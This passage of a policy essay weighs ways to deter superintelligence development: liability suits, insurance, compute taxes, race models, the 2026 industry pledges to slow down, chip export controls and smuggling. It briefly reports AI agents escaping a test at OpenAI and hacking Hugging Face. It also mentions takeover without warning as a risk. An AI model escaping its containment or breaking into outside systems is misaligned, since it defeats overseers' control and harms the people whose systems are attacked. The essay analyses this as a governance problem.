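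Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a gap-filler until regulators take over. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that frontier developers impose risks on others. He has a good case for products that cause frequent small accidents, but the gap-filler view looks stronger for superintelligence. Weil's scheme depends on a court awarding damages after a lesser accident, which could not happen if a system took control without any such warning.

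### California's suit against OpenAI

A pending Californian case shows how far existing law goes. The AI agents that escaped from a test at OpenAI in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI deceived the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public, and wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

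*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes the state calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". Under strict liability, the state would not need to argue about what OpenAI could have foreseen. Bonta called the incident one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

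Forcing a company to give up its profits is a weak deterrent because it only takes back the gain. A company that expects to be caught half the time still keeps half the gain on average. OpenAI's earnings from agents it was still testing are also hard to determine. A court order would matter more, since a judge could dictate how OpenAI isolates its models and punish violations as contempt of court.

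Public nuisance cases can be slow. In 2000 Santa Clara County in California sued paint companies that had promoted lead paint, and other local governments joined. A trial judge ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion, but they settled for $305 million in 2019. A developer that expects to build superintelligence within a few years has little to fear from a judgment that might take two decades.

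### Companies that cannot pay

The threat of $100 billion in damages does little to deter a company that doesn't have the money. Even the largest stock market debut on record, Anthropic's in November 2026, raised only $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A start-up with $5 billion in assets can lose only $5 billion, so with a 10% chance of an accident it faces an expected loss of $500 million, a twentieth of the expected harm. Its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The threat of damages is therefore weakest for small, reckless newcomers.

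Compulsory insurance would close much of this gap. Harvard's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises Weil's framework, which would require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow. An insurer that covered the $100 billion award would have to charge at least $10 billion for the policy, and the start-up would not be allowed to train its model unless it could pay this first. Insurers would also want to inspect the company's precautions and charge careful developers less.

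Insurers probably wouldn't sell such a policy. The world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, hold around $700 billion of capital, so one $100 billion policy would tie up a seventh of it. Nuclear power had the same difficulty. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear plants must now carry $500 million of private insurance each. If an accident costs more, the operators of all reactors share the bill, up to about $16 billion in total. The Act limits their liability to roughly that amount, so it spares them the full cost of the worst accidents. AI companies would probably ask for a similar limit, which would spare them from paying for the part of the risk that Weil most wants them to cover.

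Sharing the cost of an accident gives each nuclear operator a stake in its competitors' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and its ratings influence their insurance premiums. If OpenAI had to help pay for an accident at xAI, it would have a reason to insist on seeing xAI's precautions.

So far, insurers have mostly pulled back from covering AI. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broad AI exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors. But underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies from the Canadian start-up Armilla that pay out when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Financial Times reported in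 October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, which is 0.3% of the award in the example. One of the newspaper's sources said the cover was much lower.

### Taxes, prizes and shared profits

Developers would pay a tax on compute before any harm occurs, without a lawsuit, but an ordinary rate would change very little. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million hours of H100 time, which costs $56 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A 10% tax would add less than $6 million, which is under an hour's revenue for Anthropic. To charge the run for $10 billion of expected harm, the tax would have to be about 180 times the cost of the compute, and at that level it would work much like a ban. A flat rate would also burden harmless small models, so a sensible tax would start at a high threshold and rise steeply. It would still not account for danger that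 comes from better algorithms, and it would charge careful developers the same rate as careless ones.

Taxes on training compute remain proposals. In 2025 more than 30 American states exempted data centres from sales tax on their equipment, which in effect subsidises compute. Dario Amodei suggested that year that the government could take perhaps 3% of the revenue companies earn from the use of their models. Such a tax would raise money for people who lose from AI, but it would hardly affect the choice between a safe model and a dangerous one.

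Governments can also pay for restraint. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in 2025. This helps academics who would otherwise lack money, but it is far too small to draw a company away from a prize worth hundreds of billions. A more ambitious model is the promise several governments and the Gates Foundation made in 2009 to spend $1.5 billion on pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, so manufacturers knew there would be a market. A government could similarly promise to buy medical AI that cannot act outside its own field, giving developers a safer way to make money.

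Limits on profit reduce the potential payoff from developing advanced AI. When OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. An investor that put in $1 billion could still make $100 billion, so the cap would only have mattered after extraordinary success. OpenAI abolished the cap in 2025. SoftBank, the lead investor in a $40 billion funding round that year, could have halved the round if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

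Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a broader version in *The Windfall Clause* (2020), under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits. Suppose a company pledged half its profits above 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion a year. If it made $3.2 trillion in profit, it would give away $1 trillion and keep $2.2 trillion. This would cut the prize by 31%. If the chance of detection is 50% and there is no reward for compliance, the penalty needed to deter the company would also fall by 31%.

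Sharing does more to discourage racing if the money goes to the losers. Abraham and colleagues' condition for a prisoner's dilemma, which they derived for countries, can illustrate this. Suppose first place is worth 100, second place is worth nothing and the shared harm from recklessness is 20. A cautious company has a 50% chance of beating another cautious company but only a 20% chance of beating a reckless one. Recklessness then adds (0.5 − 0.2) × 100 = 30 to a company's expected winnings, which is more than the harm, so both companies race. If the winner gives a quarter of the prize to the runner-up, the gap between first and second place shrinks to 50. The gain from recklessness falls to 15, which is less than the harm, so mutual caution becomes stable.

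| Instrument | What the developer expects | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence and nuisance suits | Damages or court orders, years later | In force; California's case is pending |
| Weil's punitive damages | An average charge equal to the uncompensable harm | Proposal |
| Compulsory insurance for frontier AI | A premium before training | Proposal |
| Tax on training compute | A certain cost for every large run | Proposal |
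| Grants for safety research | Small payments for safer work | In use |
| Cap on investors' returns | A smaller prize after extreme success | OpenAI abolished its cap in 2025 |
| Windfall clause | A smaller prize after extreme success | Proposal |

### How much caution a leader can afford

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI is safe. More safety means slower work, and the fastest team wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

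Take two teams that know each other's abilities, and let the leader be ahead by Δ, measured as a share of what full safety would cost in speed. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also what it can expect to get. It stays behind as long as

s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore afford safety of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster that remains.

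| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 20% | 0% |

A company two months ahead can spend two months on caution without being overtaken if enmity is full, and four months if enmity is 0.5. At the lower level, its rival would rather see a careful competitor win than take the extra risk of overtaking.

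Companies can escape this limit if they slow down together. Suppose both promise full safety. The leader still wins, and the follower gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. If the follower broke its promise, it could get almost 1 − Δ, where Δ is the leader's advantage, for a gain of almost e − Δ. With an advantage of 0.2, this gain is about 0.8 under full enmity but only about 0.05 when enmity is 0.25. Even a modest penalty could therefore sustain an agreement between companies that share profits or trust each other's intentions, while bitter rivals need heavy penalties.

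In the paper's model, the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind knows how much safety to sacrifice to catch up. But the teams cannot make agreements, so the model leaves out the main benefit of openness, that companies can check whether their rivals have slowed down.

### The pledges of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that described intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow the whole field.

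*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps in September. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its competitors did. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei by the evening of the proposal. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to all of them, had dissented two days earlier.

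*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further on 30 November. The company had planned to start pretraining its next models that month but put this off until January, a delay of six weeks or more, to protect the models better against theft and improve their alignment. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

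None of these steps depends on what rivals do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks for legislation to bind everyone, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has promised to build more slowly but has not promised to stop short of superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimates that the six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's research would continue in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

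Waiting periods do more, because they slow the research itself. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimate of the delay to superintelligence on the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Even these delays are modest, because researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

| Waiting period after each new model | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
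|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

All these figures come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing Anthropic to a driver who slows down slightly in thick fog near the Grand Canyon when the only safe course is to stop.

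### Where to set the limit

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the day Anthropic announced its delay. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while calling it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

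Such limits need a metric, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely fragments. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

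Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it also reflects progress from better algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, who considers perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. OpenAI published its own figures, although Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

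Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He values the loss as a research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. First, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems, so it misses much of what makes a model capable. Second, companies could easily game it. Third, a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead. That could make matters worse, because reinforcement learning trains a model to succeed, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect such training to produce systems with goals of their own.

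Companies would also need to measure the loss on the same text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) notes that OpenAI used material from its own code, which its competitors presumably do not have. The paper also finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the new pace, OpenAI would reach a limit set 0.1 below its current loss in under eight months, compared with four and a half years at the old pace. Companies could therefore reach a fixed limit much sooner than expected when it was set, and they would need to have safeguards ready by then.

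### Competition and antitrust law

Amodei, quoted by Ortutay, says the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up half its lead. If all the American companies agreed to slow down together, they could delay until Chinese developers caught up, but even that would give them less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. To delay longer, American companies would have to accept falling behind, or Chinese companies would have to slow down too.

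Some safety policies already allow for competitive pressure. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause keeps a company from falling behind because of its own caution, but if every company has one, the least careful developer can set the safety standard for all of them.

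A binding agreement between the companies to delay AI models could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, makes it a crime for competitors to agree to restrict output, with up to ten years in prison for individuals. The companies' good intentions would probably not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to compete on price, rejecting its argument that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and they settled. A prosecutor might see an agreement to delay AI models as similar, even though its purpose was to reduce harm.

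In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. Companies run less antitrust risk if each adopts a limit independently, as Pachocki suggests. But a promise to slow down only if a rival does the same is close to offering an agreement. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence and protects participants from antitrust claims. Using that law for a slowdown would be unusual, and the administration would have to want one.

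### Investors and broken promises

Investors did not punish Anthropic for the six-week delay. Ortutay reports that its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise may have had other causes, and investors may have thought that such a short delay would cost the company little. A year's delay, with competitors still releasing new models, would test investors' support much more. In September, Karpf (2026) noted in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market debut. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can legally weigh its public mission against profit, but it still needs investors to pay for chips.

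Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator inside Anthropic could report that the company had broken its 14-day rule, but could not fine it or stop the research. The company might then lose staff and customers, and Amodei believes such pressures are strong. He says rival companies almost always become more interested in a safety practice when recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it.

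Suits like California's could be another way to enforce a pledge. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and if he wins on that claim, other prosecutors could sue companies that publicly promise to slow down and then do not. Companies might respond by making vaguer promises. A law requiring each company to state its limits precisely would prevent this, and courts could then hold even a reluctant company to those limits.

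## Controlling chips and data centres

A developer that ignores laws, fines and pledges still needs thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model. The best chips depend on a handful of companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. Those governments can decide who gets the chips, and a data centre's host government can decide whether the centre can run.

### The supply chain

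Making a chip starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a disc of silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Each costs well over $150 million. ASML has never shipped one to China, because the Dutch government has withheld a licence since 2019. But Chinese factories have many older machines, which can print fairly advanced chips at a higher cost and with more defects. These machines need spare parts and servicing, which a government could also block. American and Japanese companies make most of the other equipment in a chip factory.

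Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips but owns no factory. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which all have large American operations, sell most of the software that chip designers use. In May 2025 the American government stopped sales of this software to China, then allowed them again in July as part of a trade deal.

TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips and joins them to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep a chip busy. Nearly all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC's Chinese counterpart, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely because it lacks the best lithography machines. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) do not expect China to produce such machines itself until after 2030.

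Finished chips go to server makers, then to dealers and cloud companies. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over advanced chips made abroad if the factory relies on American technology. An Nvidia chip can travel from Taiwan to a server plant in Malaysia and on to a data centre in Indonesia without entering the United States, but each step may still need an American licence.

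A data centre needs land, a building permit and a lot of electricity. No foreign government can switch off China's power supply, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's vast construction of power plants as its advantage over the United States. The table gives rough estimates of how quickly each cut-off would work.

| Step | Who can withhold it | When a cut-off would affect training |
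|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Netherlands, United States, Japan | After years, or months for spare parts |
| Design software | United States | After a year or more |
| Chip manufacturing | Taiwan, United States | After months |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, United States | After months |
| Finished chips | United States | After months |
| Data centres and electricity | Host country | Within minutes of a shutdown order |

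The controls a country can apply abroad take effect slowly, so stopping a training run already under way there requires the host government's cooperation.

### Why withholding chips is denial

Withholding chips is a form of deterrence by denial. In the first section's model, if the prize is worth 100, the chance of being caught is 50% and compliance earns no reward, the penalty must exceed 100 to deter. If a shortage of chips cuts an undetected project's chance of success to 40%, the penalty need only exceed 40.

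Denying access to chips also restrains people whom no penalty would deter. A leader who expects to dominate the world might accept sanctions, and a group convinced that superintelligence will be benevolent might accept prison, but neither can train a model without the chips. Denial works even if they doubt that the danger is real or that a threat is credible.

However, the United States, which has the most control over the chip supply, is also home to the leading developers. Its export controls restrain foreign developers but not the companies closest to superintelligence. To restrain those companies, it would have to withhold chips, permits or electricity at home, which most supporters of export controls do not want. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), for example, argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have a narrow window in which to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

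### American export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, has changed the rules many times since. In late 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the restrictions to more equipment and to high-bandwidth memory. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

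In January 2026 BIS made it possible to sell China some powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a company's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen remote users, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment. The limit on sales to China rises when American companies buy more.

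A rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Those chips would take two months to match the training of DeepSeek-R1 and more than four years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

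Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips across several sites that work as one network. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies based in the United States. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

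The rule also makes it harder for a chip designer to order AI chips under false pretences. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a component made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC was not allowed to supply Huawei. Manufacturers must now presume that an advanced chip is for a data centre unless the designer is an approved company or the chip passes one of a shrinking number of tests.

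BIS (2026) calls the hardware "super intelligence" chips in its press release, but the rule does not restrict the development of superintelligence. Its stated purpose is to stop foreign companies from getting round existing restrictions while American technology spreads worldwide.

Congress may tighten the controls further. Bloomberg reported on 8 December that the House's annual defence bill contains three acts on chip exports and that Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). As introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, as it can with arms sales, and the Match Act would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott,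 the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed adding such measures a few days before Bloomberg's report.

### Smuggling and enforcement

Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up cases from indictments and investigative journalism and finds evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, its median estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000.

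Trade statistics provide further evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with smuggling worth more than $3 billion but does not prove it, because customs offices often disagree about the value or origin of goods.

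*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds the same methods in four federal cases since 2025, in which shell companies used false paperwork to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. Offenders face up to 20 years in prison under American export law, and BIS can impose a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction. A dealer who buys servers for $1 million and resells them for $1.5 million makes $500,000. If the only penalty were a $2 million fine, smuggling would be profitable on average unless the chance of being caught was above 25%. A shell company with no assets can also close without paying the fine.

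The largest known case involves Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with close ties to China. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that the company spent at least $4.6 billion on Nvidia servers, which it rented to Chinese firms such as Alibaba, and that American officials also suspect it of smuggling. On 8 December, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had tied the company to smuggling Nvidia chips. BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2024, about 4% of what Megaspeed spent on servers.

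Renting let Chinese companies use the chips without moving them to China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power. In October, before the new rule, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relayed a South China Morning Post forecast that China's remote access would grow from the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Rented chips are easier to cut off than smuggled ones, because the data centre's owner can close the customer's account and could lose its business if it doesn't.

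### Location checks, registries and on-chip limits

The Chip Security Act, one of the three acts in the defence bill, would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location, which would make it easier to notice when one goes missing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips.

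The time a chip takes to reply to a message limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A trusted server in Singapore sends a request, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other device has. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing, which is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler could delay the reply, but this would only make the chip seem farther away. However, a slow reply may only mean a slow network, and the method is too coarse to show which side of a nearby border a chip is on. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 kilometres from China. An owner could also disconnect the chip, and someone would then have to look for it in person.

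The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives have told him, though never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

The Chip Security Act may have little effect if officials choose the weakest option it allows. The version that a House committee passed in March, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" audits. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit and move them back afterwards, and argues that inspections should come at random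 or at very short notice.

A chip registry would record the serial number, owner and location of every AI chip from the factory onwards, much as countries register cars. Few factories make these chips, so a registry could include nearly all new ones, but millions are already in use. The United States has no general registry, though export licences and company reports give officials a partial record.

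Researchers have also proposed building limits into the chips themselves. One design would stop a chip from working unless its owner regularly obtained a new digital licence. Another would allow fast connections only within a fixed group of chips, so that nobody could combine them into a larger cluster, which could help to enforce a treaty limit. No American law requires either design, and it is unclear whether they would withstand a government that had the chips and years to tamper with them. Buyers may also refuse such chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any, but a mandatory off switch would have confirmed the regulators' suspicions.

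### What the controls have achieved

Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It will make about 1.5 million chips to Nvidia's 6 million, and its new Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. They expect Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030.

Memory is another constraint. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply that year, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

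In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (November 2026) estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They counted the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They arrived at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at the site by early 2028.

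Absolute computing capacity matters more for deterring superintelligence, though, than China's position in the race. The table assumes that each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Real training runs would take perhaps two or three times as long as that rate implies, because chips sit idle until data arrives.

| Computing capacity | H100-equivalents | Time for a run of 10²⁶ operations |
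|---|---|---|
| Threshold of the November 2026 rule | 760 | 4.2 years |
| 20-megawatt data centre filled with H100s | 15,000 | 11 weeks |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 2 weeks |
| Median estimate of chips smuggled to China | 660,000 | 2 days |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | 1 day |

Horinger could therefore carry out a training run above every compute threshold in current law, and a covert project would need only a small share of the chips that smugglers have already delivered. Current export controls limit how much AI a country can develop and use, but they cannot rule out one dangerous training run.

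The controls have also had less effect on Chinese models than on Chinese chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has about nine times as much computing power as China, yet Amodei says that American companies are seldom more than six to 12 months ahead. Chinese companies make up some of the difference by training on the outputs of American models, which does not require smuggling. Parrack argues that the advantage in computing power will matter more as AI takes over AI research, because a country with more chips can run more AI systems as researchers. If so, the controls would give American companies room to slow down without losing their lead.

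Critics reply that the controls have pushed China to build its own chip supply, which other countries cannot withhold. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that over two hours, the median request waited 277 milliseconds for the first word fragment and then received about 138 fragments a second. This is a fast commercial service, although DeepSeek could reuse earlier computation for most of the input. But the figures cover running a finished model, which is easier than training one, and they are not evidence that Huawei can make enough chips.

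Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, explain that the two companies need each other because DeepSeek cannot buy enough computing power and Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to show that its chips work. DeepSeek's engineers therefore write the software that makes Huawei's chips useful, and Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. There are also signs of progress in training. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

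Both readings can be right, because the controls slow China now and give it more reason to become independent later. They are not its only reason, since it set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main controls. One response is to sell China chips, which weakens demand for Huawei's, but withhold the machines for making them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warns that three million H200s sold in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Those chips would also more than double China's computing power at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies was roughly 2 million H100-equivalents.

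Controls on lithography machines and memory look more valuable for preventing superintelligence than controls on chips alone, because they keep China dependent on foreign suppliers for longer. That gives governments perhaps until the early 2030s to use their control of the supply chain in negotiations. China also has some leverage. In October 2025 it announced restrictions on rare earths that singled out their use in advanced chipmaking, then suspended them a month later in a trade truce.

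### China's draft controls on AI exports

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

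These controls could keep a dangerous Chinese model or training method from reaching a holdout state. Like the American controls, they do not limit what the country's own companies build at home, and neither country's rules assure the other that it will stop short of superintelligence.

### The American moratorium bill

Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March to restrict construction in the United States itself. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress enacted a set of laws and expressly ended the moratorium. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, and share the industry's wealth with the public. They would also have to prevent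 future data centres from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies, and require them to have local consent and provide union jobs.

The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers sites, whatever their stated purpose, that have a capacity above 20 megawatts and either the dense power supply or the liquid cooling typical of AI hardware. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and refuse future permits to offenders, but the bill sets no fine or prison term for building in breach of it.

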